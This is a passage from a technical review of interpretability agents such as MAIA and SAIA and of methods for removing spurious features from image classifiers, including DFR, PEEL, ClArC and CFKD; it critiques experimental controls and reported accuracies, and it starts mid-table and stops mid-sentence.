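| Units in the final layer | Number | Data for fitting it | ℓ1 penalty on the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units, original network | 512 | Biased | No | 73.1% |
| ℓ1 top 50 | 50 | Biased | Yes | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | Biased | No | 70.5% ± 5 |
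| ℓ1 top 22 | 22 | Biased | Yes | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's captions | 23 | Biased | No | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's captions | 23 | Biased | No | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | Biased | No | 83.7% |
| ℓ1, with λ tuned for accuracy | 147 | Balanced | Yes | 83.0% |
| ℓ1 top 22 | 22 | Balanced | Yes | 86.5% |

MAIA's units beat every alternative fitted on biased data, but most of the comparisons change more than the choice of units:

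| MAIA's 22 units compared with | Difference in points | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | +10.6 | Number of units, data used for the fit |
| ℓ1 top 50 | +5.8 | Number of units, penalty |
| ℓ1 top 22 | +8.0 | Penalty |
| Random 22 | +13.2 | Nothing |
| MILAN's captions | +5.1 | One extra unit |
| GPT-4V's captions | +14.7 | One extra unit |
| Balanced data, tuned λ | +0.7 | Data, number of units, penalty |
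| Balanced data, top 22 | −2.8 | Data, penalty |

Random selection is the cleanest control. Rott Shaham and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 22 units from the same 50 and fitted the same unpenalised regression to each, using the same images. If the ±5 points is the standard deviation across these sets, MAIA's result is 2.6 standard deviations above their average, and only about one random set in 250 would do as well. MAIA's choice is therefore much better than chance, but this comparison can't show why. A random set may contain hardly any units that respond to bulldogs, for instance, while MAIA looks for units that each identify a breed.

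The caption rows test whether the experiments are necessary. In these rows, a person chose units from descriptions of the exemplars, without any new images. When GPT-4V, the model behind MAIA, wrote the descriptions, the selected units did slightly worse than the random average. This suggests that MAIA's advantage comes from its experiments and not just from GPT-4V's ability to interpret pictures.

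MILAN's captions complicate this because they too are based on exemplars alone, but they led to 78.6%, almost 10 points more than GPT-4V's. If random sets of units vary by 5 points, single selections can easily differ by that much through luck, and MAIA's 5.1-point lead over MILAN is about that size. Repeating the selections several times would show whether the lead is real.

The weakness of exemplars also matters for later work. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), agents screen the features of a model that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, in chest X-rays. Each agent receives the five training images that activate a feature most, with the active region marked, and scores the feature from 0 for real evidence of the condition to 10 for a spurious cue such as a chest drain. The marked region should help the agent tell a drain from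 a lung. But the agents run no experiments, so their task is closer to choosing from captions than to what MAIA does.

### Comparison with balanced data

Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA's accuracy approaches that of fitting on balanced data. MAIA closes 10.6 of the 13.4 points between the original network and the best balanced result, or about 79%. It closes 5.8 of the 8.6 points between the ℓ1 top 50 and the same balanced result, or 67%.

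Each balanced fit uses only 320 images, though, and the accuracy is averaged over ten such sets. Rott Shaham and colleagues kept the sets small on purpose, to compare MAIA with someone who has a small balanced collection rather than someone who has labelled the background of every image in a large validation set. This is reasonable, but it means that 86.5% is not an upper limit for balanced data. The last-layer retraining method they cite, discussed further in the next section, combines several balanced sets.

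The 83.0% is an even weaker reference point. To choose λ, they repeatedly fitted the layer on half of the 320 images and checked it on the other half, which led to a median of 147 units. Forcing the number down to 22 gave a result 3.5 points higher. The tuning evidently did not find the best penalty for the switched backgrounds, so MAIA's 0.7-point lead over the tuned version is weak evidence of how it compares with balanced data used well.

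### The missing refit

Rott Shaham and colleagues included the top 22 units by ℓ1 to check whether MAIA's gain comes only from using fewer units. Going from 50 units to 22 with ℓ1 alone lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, while doing so with MAIA raises it by 5.8. They conclude that sparsity isn't the only reason for the improvement.

But they scored the two sets of 22 units differently. The ℓ1 rows use the penalised model directly, while MAIA's units got a new fit with no penalty. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps as well as setting others to zero. Reaching only 22 units requires a strong penalty, so the remaining weights may be far from the best ones for those units. The 8-point gap therefore reflects both the choice of units and the removal of the penalty.

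A useful control would be to refit the ℓ1 top 22 units without a penalty on the same images and test the result. Nearly all of the 8-point gain would be due to MAIA's choice of units if the control scored 76%, but most of it would be due to the refit if the control scored 82%. The 5.8-point gain over the ℓ1 top 50 may also be partly due to the refit, so those units need the same control.

The refit could also make the ℓ1 units worse, because without a penalty the new layer can fit the biased data more closely, including the backgrounds. The random sets give some indirect evidence about the refit's effect. They had the unpenalised refit and still averaged only 70.5%, so dropping the penalty does not guarantee high accuracy. It would have to add 8 points to the ℓ1 top 22 to explain the whole gap. This seems unlikely, but a random set is a poor substitute for those units, and the missing unpenalised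 refit on them would take seconds to run.

The first version of the paper, from April 2024, lacked the two rows based on captions. Rott Shaham and colleagues added them in the version published at ICML that year, and the February 2025 revision has the same numbers. The new rows strengthen the case for MAIA because they use the unpenalised refit, but neither later version reports that refit for the ℓ1 units.

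Another useful check would be to fit a layer on the 28 units that MAIA rejected. If those units mostly respond to the background, the layer should do very badly on the switched test set. If it does fairly well, MAIA probably discarded many good units.

### What MAIA knew in advance

As Rott Shaham and colleagues stress, MAIA had no balanced data or background labels, and they never told it what the spurious correlations were. But the prompt names the four breeds and lists the environments the network has seen, which are the five backgrounds in this version of Spawrious: beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow. It leaves out only which breed goes with which background.

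The list was meant to keep MAIA's test images similar to the training data, since a picture of a poodle or a close-up of a dog's face might activate a unit in ways unrelated to its normal behaviour. But the list also shows MAIA what to vary, and in most real cases nobody can supply one. The experiment shows that MAIA can sort units when the likely cue is known, but not whether it would discover an unexpected one.

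With a known list of breeds and environments, much simpler methods might do the same job. Four breeds and five environments make 20 combinations. A short script could generate 20 images of each, measure all 512 units on the 400 images, and keep the units that respond to one breed in all five environments. This fixed pipeline would need no language model to design the experiments, and it would test every unit on far more images than MAIA tends to use. Comparing it with MAIA would show whether choosing each experiment based on the last one's results helps on this task.

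MAIA also had a tool that could generate pictures of any breed against any background, so it could produce something very close to balanced Spawrious images without having access to them. Someone with the same tool could generate 320 balanced pictures, label them by their prompts, and fit the final layer on those directly. The paper doesn't try this either.

The similarity between the generated pictures and the dataset matters for both alternatives and for MAIA itself. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that MAIA did not have the dataset's own generator, because it used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Spawrious images came from version 1.4. But these are successive releases of the same model, so the classifier had probably trained on pictures very similar to those in MAIA's experiments. Spawrious is a favourable test in this respect. A classifier trained on real photographs might respond differently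 to generated images, which would make the agent's conclusions less reliable.

### One dataset and one network

The 83.7% result comes from one version of one dataset, one trained network and, as far as the paper reports, one run of MAIA on each unit. Most of the uncertainty comes from what would change in a repeat, such as the trained network, the images MAIA generates and its verdicts on borderline units. The sampling error is small, about ±0.6 points if Rott Shaham and colleagues used all four test combinations at 3,168 images each.

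Lynch and colleagues report 72.15% for their standard network, with ±0.03 next to it. The ±0.03 is presumably a fraction, meaning about 3 percentage points, since separately trained networks rarely agree to within a few hundredths of a point. Variation of that size wouldn't erase a 10-point improvement, but it could matter for the smaller gaps in the table.

The choice of dataset may matter more. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods and found that which methods work often depends on the benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They argue that a useful benchmark must make standard training fail on some groups and must separate good methods from bad ones. It should also rank methods similarly to other benchmarks on which the spurious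 correlation causes similar difficulty. Spawrious appears to meet the first two criteria, but they did not test it for the third.

They measure that difficulty by comparing two networks on the worst group, one with standard training and one trained with more weight on rare groups. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of the probability the reweighted network assigns to the correct labels divided by the probability the standard network assigns to them. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation is a major obstacle in Waterbirds but not in NICO++. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own data. By that reasoning, MAIA's result is most relevant to datasets with a few distinct backgrounds, each closely tied to one class.

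Even within Spawrious, Rott Shaham and colleagues chose one of the easier versions. Lynch and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 scored 65.65% on the hard one-to-one version and 47.02% on the hardest version, in which pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. MAIA has more room to improve accuracy on these harder versions, but fewer of the network's units may be worth keeping.

The paper also reports only the average accuracy on the switched backgrounds. An average of 83.7% could come from about 95% on three breeds and 50% on the fourth, so worst-group accuracy could still be poor. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the original backgrounds, which would show how much accuracy the classifier loses when its final layer can use only 22 of 512 units. A table of which breeds the network confuses before and after the repair would show whether the errors that disappeared were caused by the background.

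Methods without an agent had already reached about the same accuracy. On the same version of Spawrious, also with a ResNet-18, Lynch and colleagues report 83.85% for CORAL and 84.21% for CausIRL. Both methods train the network to produce similar activations on two batches of training data that have different proportions of each background. Both require knowing which batch each image came from, and they change how the whole network is trained, whereas MAIA's repair only replaces the final layer of an already trained network. Another method without an agent, Group DRO, scored 68.72%, below standard training. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also includes Spawrious in its tests of a different repair, which edits suspected cues in the training images.

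## Other ways to remove a spurious feature

MAIA's repair, which reached 83.7% on Spawrious, replaces only the final layer. An older method does the same, but it keeps every unit and changes the training data instead.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the usual way.
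2. Collect a small set of other images in which all groups are the same size, with as many waterbirds on land as on water, for instance.
3. Freeze everything up to the last layer and fit a new last layer on the balanced set.

Delzer and Bender explain that the method assumes standard training has already taught the network to recognise the object, and only the last layer gives too much weight to the cue. In the invented corgi example, the corgi's shape was worth 2 points and snow was worth 3. If every breed appears in snow equally often, snow no longer helps to predict the breed, so refitting the last layer should give it little weight.

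DFR needs group labels for the balanced set, and the smallest group limits that set's size. With only 20 images of waterbirds on land, the balanced set has 80 images across the four groups. Ali Alavi re-ran DFR for *Peel, Don't Whack* and used more of the available images by drawing 20 balanced subsets, fitting a last layer to each and averaging the weights.

DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet from 74.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 89.9% on CelebA, in under a minute per network. It also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 93.8%. Group DRO, which used group labels for the full training set, reached worst-group accuracies of 86.3% on Waterbirds and 87.6% on CelebA.

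The repaired network still relied partly on the background. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed 13.1% of the original network's predictions on the test set and 8.4% of the repaired network's. A balanced fit can even out the errors between groups without removing all of the reliance.

DFR fails if the network never learned to recognise the object. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues added: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. He then retrained the network on images with the cues randomised. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. In a similar test on birds, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer worked nearly as well as retraining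 the whole network (95.7% against 98.2%). MAIA's repair has the same limit, since dropping units can't add a feature that the network lacks.

### Ranking images by a spurious unit

*Spuriosity Rankings*, by Mazda Moayeri and colleagues, uses a unit's activation in place of group labels. People first look at the units that matter most for a class and decide which respond to something spurious. If they judge that a unit for "otter" responds to water, they sort all the otter photographs by that unit's activation, which puts otters in water at the top and otters on dry land at the bottom.

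The difference in accuracy between the two ends of the ranking measures how much worse a classifier does when the cue is missing. The classifier can be a different network from the one that supplied the unit, so one round of human judgements can work for many models. The photographs at the bottom are also the ones needed for a balanced set, and Moayeri and colleagues fine-tune the last layer on them.

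In MAIA's Spawrious data, for example, sorting the corgi images by how strongly they activate a snow unit would put the beach images at the bottom. All four breeds appear on beaches equally often, so these images could form a small balanced set without anyone labelling the backgrounds.

The ranking is less reliable if the unit responds to the object as well as the spurious feature. For example, if the "water" unit also responds a little to the otter's fur, the bottom of the ranking will contain otters that are small, blurred or half hidden, and the accuracy gap will partly reflect how hard those pictures are. MAIA's experiments could help because people judge the units only from example images, but an agent can test whether a unit responds to the water or to the otter before anyone uses it to sort images.

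### Editing the suspected cue

Both methods above need some real photographs without the cue. PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), which Alavi proposes, creates images without the cue by editing photographs. If a network is trained on birds with randomly chosen backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it does not help the network classify the birds.

A complication is that a dataset can contain several cues, and removing one can make the classifier worse on some images. *Peel, Don't Whack* analyses this in a simplified model with independent cues. If cue j agrees with the label in a share ρⱼ of the training images, its strength is

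sⱼ = log(ρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ))

and the strength of the object itself, s₀, has the same form. The classifier labels a group of images correctly exactly when

s₀ + (total strength of the cues that agree with the label) − (total strength of the cues that disagree) > 0

Randomising a cue in training removes it from both totals. Suppose the object agrees with the label 80% of the time and three cues agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their strengths are about 1.4, 2.9, 2.0 and 0.4. Take the images in which only the second cue is misleading:

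| Repair | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 + 2.9 + 0.4 − 2.0 = 2.7 | Correct |
| First cue randomised | 1.4 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.2 | Wrong |
| First and second cues randomised | 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 | Correct |

The first cue had been compensating for the second, so removing only the first makes the classifier fail on this group. The worst group, in which all three cues mislead, improves with each repair, its sum rising from −3.9 to −1.0 and then to 1.0.

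The same thing happens with real networks. UrbanCars is a dataset of cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to a second object, such as a cow. The background and the second object each match the car's class 95% of the time. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first model got wrong, cut the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds from 8.3 points to 1.2, but widened the gap for unusual second objects from 10.1 points to 16.4. A repair that drops background units could have the same side effect, which is another reason to report accuracy for every group.

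### How PEEL forms and tests hypotheses

In its basic form, PEEL starts with a list of possible edits that a person has written. A second version, MD-PEEL (for "mistake-driven"), derives the candidates from the classifier's errors:

1. For each class, it collects up to 200 held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right, and the 500 training images that it gets right most confidently.
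2. A vision-language model captions all of them. CLIP and a language model look for things that are common in one set and rare in the other.
3. A larger language model merges the differences into at most 12 hypotheses per class, of which the pipeline keeps 8. A filter is supposed to discard properties of the object itself.
4. For each hypothesis, the pipeline removes the suspected cue from 100 confident images and adds it to 100 difficult ones.
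5. It measures how far the class score moves relative to the other classes, and compares this with the effect of irrelevant edits, such as a slight blur.
6. It checks a sample of the edits for damage to the object and drops any hypothesis whose edits too often cause it.
7. It retrains the whole network on images in which the surviving cues vary at random, then starts again with the new network.

One run on Waterbirds hypothesized that landbird photographs with "a forested environment" are easy and those with "a seaside setting" are hard. Replacing the land background in the confidently classified images lowered the score margin by 9.9, while the blur lowered it by 3.0. Giving the difficult landbirds a land background raised the margin by 9.1.

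MD-PEEL runs experiments, but it is a fixed pipeline. Language models write the captions, hypotheses and editing instructions, while the order of the steps, the number of images, the statistical test and the stopping rule are all set in advance.

Its results do affect later rounds, because each examines the network as repaired by the previous round. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, one of five runs found the watermark only in the second round, after the first had dealt with the background. But the second round repeats the first round's procedure, whereas an agent such as MAIA can respond to an odd result by designing a different test.

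### What the hypothesis test adds

Alavi made the edits in two ways. An exact editor swaps the background, the watermark or the second object, using the layers from which he or others composed the images. A language model matches each hypothesis to one of these three swaps, or to none. A generative editor uses text-guided image models and works on any photograph.

The figures below for the exact editor pool nine runs on three datasets, and those for the generative editor pool one run on each of six benchmarks. Precision is the share of hypotheses that contain a keyword for the true cue. Alavi fixed the keyword lists in advance.

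| | Exact editor | Generative editor |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 144 | 118 |
| Hypotheses with a possible edit | 89 | 118 |
| Passed the test | 89 | 47 |
| Kept after the check for damage | 89 | 42 |
| Precision before the test | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Precision of the kept hypotheses | 0.54 | 0.40 |

With the exact editor, the test rejected nothing. Precision rose only because the language model found no matching operation for 55 hypotheses, such as those about sailboats and seagulls. The 89 tests used only 26 distinct edits. "Vegetation", "bamboo" and "a seaside setting" all led to the same background swap, so the test could show that the classifier relied on the background but not which of these descriptions was right.

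With the generative editor, the test became much stricter and rejected 71 of 118 hypotheses, but precision rose by only about 9 points. The gain was small partly because of the keyword lists, which count "vegetation" as a hit and "waterfront scenes" as a miss. Even so, these results are little evidence that the test separates true hypotheses from false ones.

The irrelevant edits were a weak comparison too. Replacing one forest with another should not count as evidence that a classifier relies on forests, but 10 of 30 such placebo edits passed the original test. When Alavi added placebos to the comparison, no placebo edits passed and all the real edits still did. He made this change after seeing the results, so the revised test needs a new trial. MAIA's experiments would benefit from the same control. If replacing grass with sand lowers a unit's activation, the agent should also replace the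 grass with different grass.

### Accuracy after the repair

The table gives worst-group accuracy for each method, all using the same ResNet-50. DFR and group DRO use group labels, while ShortcutProbe and MD-PEEL don't. ShortcutProbe learns the directions in the network's activations that lead to mistakes, then retrains the last layer to ignore them.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious, hard one-to-one | Spawrious, hard many-to-many |
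|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 82.4% | 88.5% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | – | 94.1% | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 42.8% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

With exact edits, MD-PEEL beats the methods that use group labels. But the list of three operations reveals most of the answer, much as the list of environments in MAIA's prompt did. Exact edits also require images made of separate layers, which ordinary photographs are not.

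Results are mixed with the generated edits, which are the fairer test. MD-PEEL beats standard training on every benchmark except CelebA, but ShortcutProbe does better than MD-PEEL on three of the five and takes about a minute at most. MD-PEEL's best results are on Spawrious, where it raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 89.1% on the hard one-to-one version and from 61.3% to 75.2% on the many-to-many version. These figures can't be compared with MAIA's 83.7%, because MAIA was tested on an easier version with a smaller network.

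The image editor is the main weakness. Its edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of the training images, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the kind of background. Some of the accepted edits were not meant to change it. On CelebA, the hypothesis about men passed the test in one run, but the pipeline then dropped it because 11 of the 33 edits it checked had changed the hair colour or the person. The remaining hypotheses in that run were "beard" and a sports stadium. No hypothesis survived in the other two runs, so the pipeline left the network unchanged.

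A pilot study is also relevant to MAIA because it tested Instruct-Pix2Pix, the editor in MAIA's library. On its own, this editor redrew the bird or car in 75% to 81% of the images when told to change something else. A vision-language model then checked the edits, but 38% to 81% of those it accepted, depending on the dataset, had altered the object. MAIA edits images it has just generated, which may be easier. Still, if a vision-language model newer than MAIA's description tools misses so many bad edits, those tools can't be relied on to catch them.

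Such errors seriously harm a classifier trained on the edited images. On the Waterbirds variant with the watermark, Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits replace the bird but keep its old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### An agent that edits weights

All of these methods fit new weights to data, but an agent could also write the new weights itself. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a vision model, some images and a tool for running the model. The agent could call the tool at most 50 times, with up to 200 images per call, or 500 for classifiers. It could read the weights freely but could not train them. It had to say whether the model had a fault, describe it, and return a set of numbers to add to the weights.

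The models were two image classifiers, a segmentation network and an object detector. The faults were of the kind that occurs when engineers move a working model to a new system:

- **Input:** the images arrive with inverted colours, rotated by 90 degrees, or with red and blue exchanged.
- **Stored weights:** a file conversion has flipped the filters, shuffled the channels or exchanged two blocks of the network.
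- **Output:** the class numbers are off by one, or the coordinates of the detector's boxes are in the wrong order.

Because the original model is available for comparison, the quality of a repair has an exact definition:

recovery = (score after the edit − score with the fault) / (original score − score with the fault)

Li, Cai and colleagues count a model as repaired if recovery is at least 0.8. In the first round, they told the agent there was a fault. In later rounds, they said there might not be one, and most of those rounds included intact models.

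| Models | Repaired | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, agent told of a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 |
| Classifiers, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 |
| All rounds and models | 123 of 162 | 12 |

The agent edited none of the 21 intact models, but with so few trials the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 13%. Successful repair depended more on the agent's diagnoses than on its editing. It repaired the model after 115 of 124 correct diagnoses and after none of the 13 wrong ones.

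The comparison methods included a set of repair scripts, fine-tuning on labelled images, and an adaptation method that makes the model's predictions more confident. The agent did no better than the scripts on faults they covered, but it did much better than the comparison methods on most other faults. For inverted colours on the ResNet-50 classifier, the agent recovered everything, while the best comparison method recovered 30%.

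After the main rounds, Li, Cai and colleagues wrote a stronger script using what they had learned from the agent's solutions. It repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, compared with 33 for the agent, and it also left the intact models unchanged. They then built 15 models with five new kinds of fault, chosen knowing that the script did not cover them. The agent repaired all 15 and the script repaired 4. They point out that five more rules would let the script cover the new faults, but the agent has the advantage that nobody had to tell it what to look for.

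Each fault is damage done to a model after training, not a spurious feature, and has an almost exact inverse. Reliance on grass is learned during training, so there is no earlier, unflawed version of the model to restore. The experiment treats the original classifier as perfect, so "no fault found" is the correct answer in this test even for an original ResNet-50 that uses the background to recognise cows.

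The agent's best evidence would also be of little use against spurious features. ResNet-50 stores each channel's mean and variance from training, and the agent looked for the first layer where new images gave different values. But a grass unit in a biased classifier behaves the same on new photographs of cows in meadows as it did in training. Without stored values, the agent struggled even with real faults. On ViT-B/16, which stores none, it repaired 4 of 12 faulty models and missed 4. With reference values from the intact model, it repaired 8 and missed none.

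When a model had two faults, the agent tended to stop after repairing the larger one. In all 12 runs on ViT-B/16 and the segmentation network, it missed a single flipped filter behind a set of shuffled channels. An agent looking for spurious features could likewise find that a classifier relies on the background but miss that it also relies on a watermark, so it should examine the repaired model again, as MD-PEEL does.

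Li, Cai and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents edit image classifiers on request, including requests to fix performance on a subgroup. Someone had already identified the problem, so the agents did not have to find it. They almost always made a simple change to the final layer, and the edited networks were three to four points less accurate than the unedited ones.

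MAIA's experiment on Spawrious lacked a control like the intact models. Running MAIA on a second classifier, trained on balanced data, would show how many good units it rejects when there are few spurious features to find.

### When few or no minority examples exist

DFR did well in the results above because the validation data contained enough minority images. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when there are too few. Eight of their nine datasets contained images of coloured squares, faces from CelebA or tissue samples from two hospitals. Each of these had 800 training images, with 8 per minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 per minority group. The ninth, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, had at least 93 training images in every group.

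They started from biased ResNet-18 networks and compared DFR and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour. Two of the three, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction v in the activations of one layer that separates images with the cue from images of the same class without it. P-ClArC then changes the activations a of every image to

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the images without the cue. This gives every image the same amount of the cue. If v points along a single unit, the formula holds that unit at a constant value, which is close to what MAIA's repair does when it drops one. The advantage of a direction is that it can also capture a cue that the network spreads over many units. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and retrains with a penalty on how strongly the class scores change along v.

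The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), is closer to PEEL. An image generator changes each picture just enough to flip the classifier's prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then says whether the class has really changed. If the generator has only made a watermark bolder, the teacher says no, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

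The table averages the accuracies that Delzer and Bender report over the nine datasets. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups. DFR, group DRO and the two ClArC methods received correct group labels.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
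| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

DFR did poorly because most of the networks had memorised the minority images during training and already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly. The loss was therefore close to zero, so retraining changed almost nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. On the follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR raised worst-group accuracy there from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method.

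CFKD had the highest balanced accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures for a dataset of 1,000 images, and might have made more mistakes than the network. CFKD also isn't dependable, since it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of the tissue data.

Choosing between methods is unreliable with so little data. Two validation images can only give an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender used such figures to pick settings for every method except CFKD. On one version of the squares, RR-ClArC's balanced accuracy was 79.6% with the correct group labels and 86.8% with automatically generated labels that were almost identical.

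Group labels are also hard to obtain in this situation. Delzer and Bender generated labels automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both that used gender as the cue.

If a minority group is empty, DFR and group DRO can't run. The ClArC methods still work as long as one class contains images both with and without the cue. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier work by Bender and colleagues found that CFKD can reduce the bias even when the cue matches the label in every training image.

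Exact edits can also make up for missing groups. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the 8,000 training images probably included none in which all four cues were misleading. PEEL still reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 43.6% for DFR and 34.4% for group DRO. However, PEEL started with a list of edits that included the four cues. MD-PEEL has to find the cues from the classifier's mistakes, which are rare when the data lacks the difficult cases. On the many-to-many version of Spawrious, it had at most five misclassified images per class, and none of the hypotheses it kept in the first run was about a location. MAIA doesn't need such mistakes, because it can generate an image of a corgi in the jungle even if the dataset has none.

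## An agent that checks its own conclusion, tested on models with planted biases

MAIA chooses when to stop experimenting, and sometimes it stops after a single striking image. SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, must first test its conclusion on new images, and it resumes experimenting if the conclusion predicts the results poorly. Li and colleagues designed it to find attribute reliance, so it studies the score a model gives to a whole concept, such as "suit" or "teddy bear", rather than the activation of one unit. To test whether the extra check helps, they built 130 object detectors and planted a known reliance in each.

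SAIA runs the same loop of hypotheses and experiments as MAIA, with similar tools, but its editing function also accepts existing images. For example, SAIA can take the real photograph with the highest score and turn day into night, whereas MAIA could only edit pictures that it had generated. SAIA receives only each image and its score, without the highlighting of the most active regions that MAIA received, so it has to work out by comparison which part of the picture matters.

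SAIA is prompted to find features that raise or lower the score even though the concept is present. The prompt lists four kinds to consider: the setting, the race, gender or age of people in the picture, technical qualities such as lighting and camera angle, and other features that correlate with the class. It also includes two sample answers, a dog classifier that gives higher scores to white dogs and a surfboard classifier that gives higher scores to beach scenes.

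### Testing a conclusion on 20 new images

When SAIA reaches a conclusion, the check runs as follows:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute.
2. An image generator turns each prompt into a picture.
3. The subject model scores the pictures.
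4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA returns its conclusion. Li and colleagues set the required gap by trial.
5. Otherwise, a new round begins. SAIA receives the 20 pictures with their prompts and scores, together with the ten real photographs that score highest, and writes a new list of hypotheses to test.

SAIA runs for at most ten rounds. If no conclusion has passed by then, it returns the one that best matched the subject model's behaviour. Most runs took two to four rounds.

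All 20 pictures contain the object, which makes this a better test of reliance than the one Rott Shaham and colleagues used for MAIA's unit descriptions, which compared images that fit the description with unrelated ones. A description that only names the object can't pass this test. SAIA's conclusion that a bird detector relies on beaches passes only if the detector scores birds on beaches higher than birds elsewhere.

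In the fifth step, the prompt presents the failed conclusion as the work of "a fellow scientist" and asks the agent to group all the high-scoring images, whichever set they came from. This wording may make it easier for the agent to abandon the conclusion, though Li and colleagues don't test whether it does.

On a poster for an ICML workshop, Li and colleagues show a run on a suit detector. SAIA looked at the highest-scoring photographs, tried black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. The check contradicted this, because some suits in corporate settings scored low and some in other settings scored high. In the next round, SAIA tried different viewing angles, then compared men with women, and concluded that the detector relied on the wearer being a man. This time, the sample images on the poster scored 0.65 to 0.75 where SAIA predicted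 high scores and 0.17 to 0.27 where it predicted low ones.

In another run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. When it checked this, pictures of classrooms without people scored only moderately, while pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA considered that interaction as the explanation instead.

One weakness of the check is that the two groups of pictures aren't matched pairs. The prompts hold the suspected attribute constant within each group and let everything else vary. If the generator mostly draws men when a prompt mentions an office, the description "corporate settings" could pass the check even if the detector actually relies on men. Changing the office behind the same man would be a cleaner test. SAIA can make such an edit during its experiments, but the check doesn't require it.

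### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues grade a finished description in much the same way, with ten generated images that should score high and ten that should score low. They apply a threshold to the subject model's scores, so that each image counts as either high or low. The predictiveness score is the share of images on which the prediction is right:

P = (predicted-high images that score high + predicted-low images that score low) / 20

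For example, suppose the description is "relies on a beach background". If 8 of the 10 birds on beaches score high and 7 of the 10 birds elsewhere score low, then P = (8 + 7) / 20 = 0.75.

To interpret this number, let h be the share of predicted-high images that score high, and l the share of predicted-low images that also score high. Then

P = 1/2 + (h − l)/2

In the example, h is 0.8 and l is 0.3. If a description is unrelated to the model's behaviour, h and l will be about equal, and P will be about 0.5 whatever the threshold. A score of 0.75 is therefore halfway between a useless description and a perfect one.

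With only 20 images, the score for a single description is imprecise. If a description would average 0.75 over many sets of images, its score on one set has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.65 and 0.85 would both be unremarkable. An average over 130 models varies much less.

### 130 detectors with a known reliance

Each test model combines Grounding DINO, the object detector also used in MAIA's synthetic neurons, with a second model that checks whether the attribute is present. For colours, materials, settings and states of the object, the second model is SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text such as "a red bus". For gender and age, it is FairFace, which classifies faces.

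If O(x) is the object detector's score for image x, the test model's score is

- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is missing;
- O(x) if both the object and the attribute are present;
- (1 − α) O(x) if the object is present but the attribute is missing.

This rule comes from the poster, and it resolves a contradiction in the paper. Li and colleagues describe α in the paper as multiplying the score, so a larger α would mean a weaker reliance, but they also write that larger values simulate a stronger one. In an appendix, they label α = 1 as "no discount" but report that accuracy collapses when α is above 0.5. With the poster's factor of 1 − α, a larger α means a stronger reliance, which also fits their discussion of the results.

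They report results for α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, with an object score of 0.8, the rule gives:

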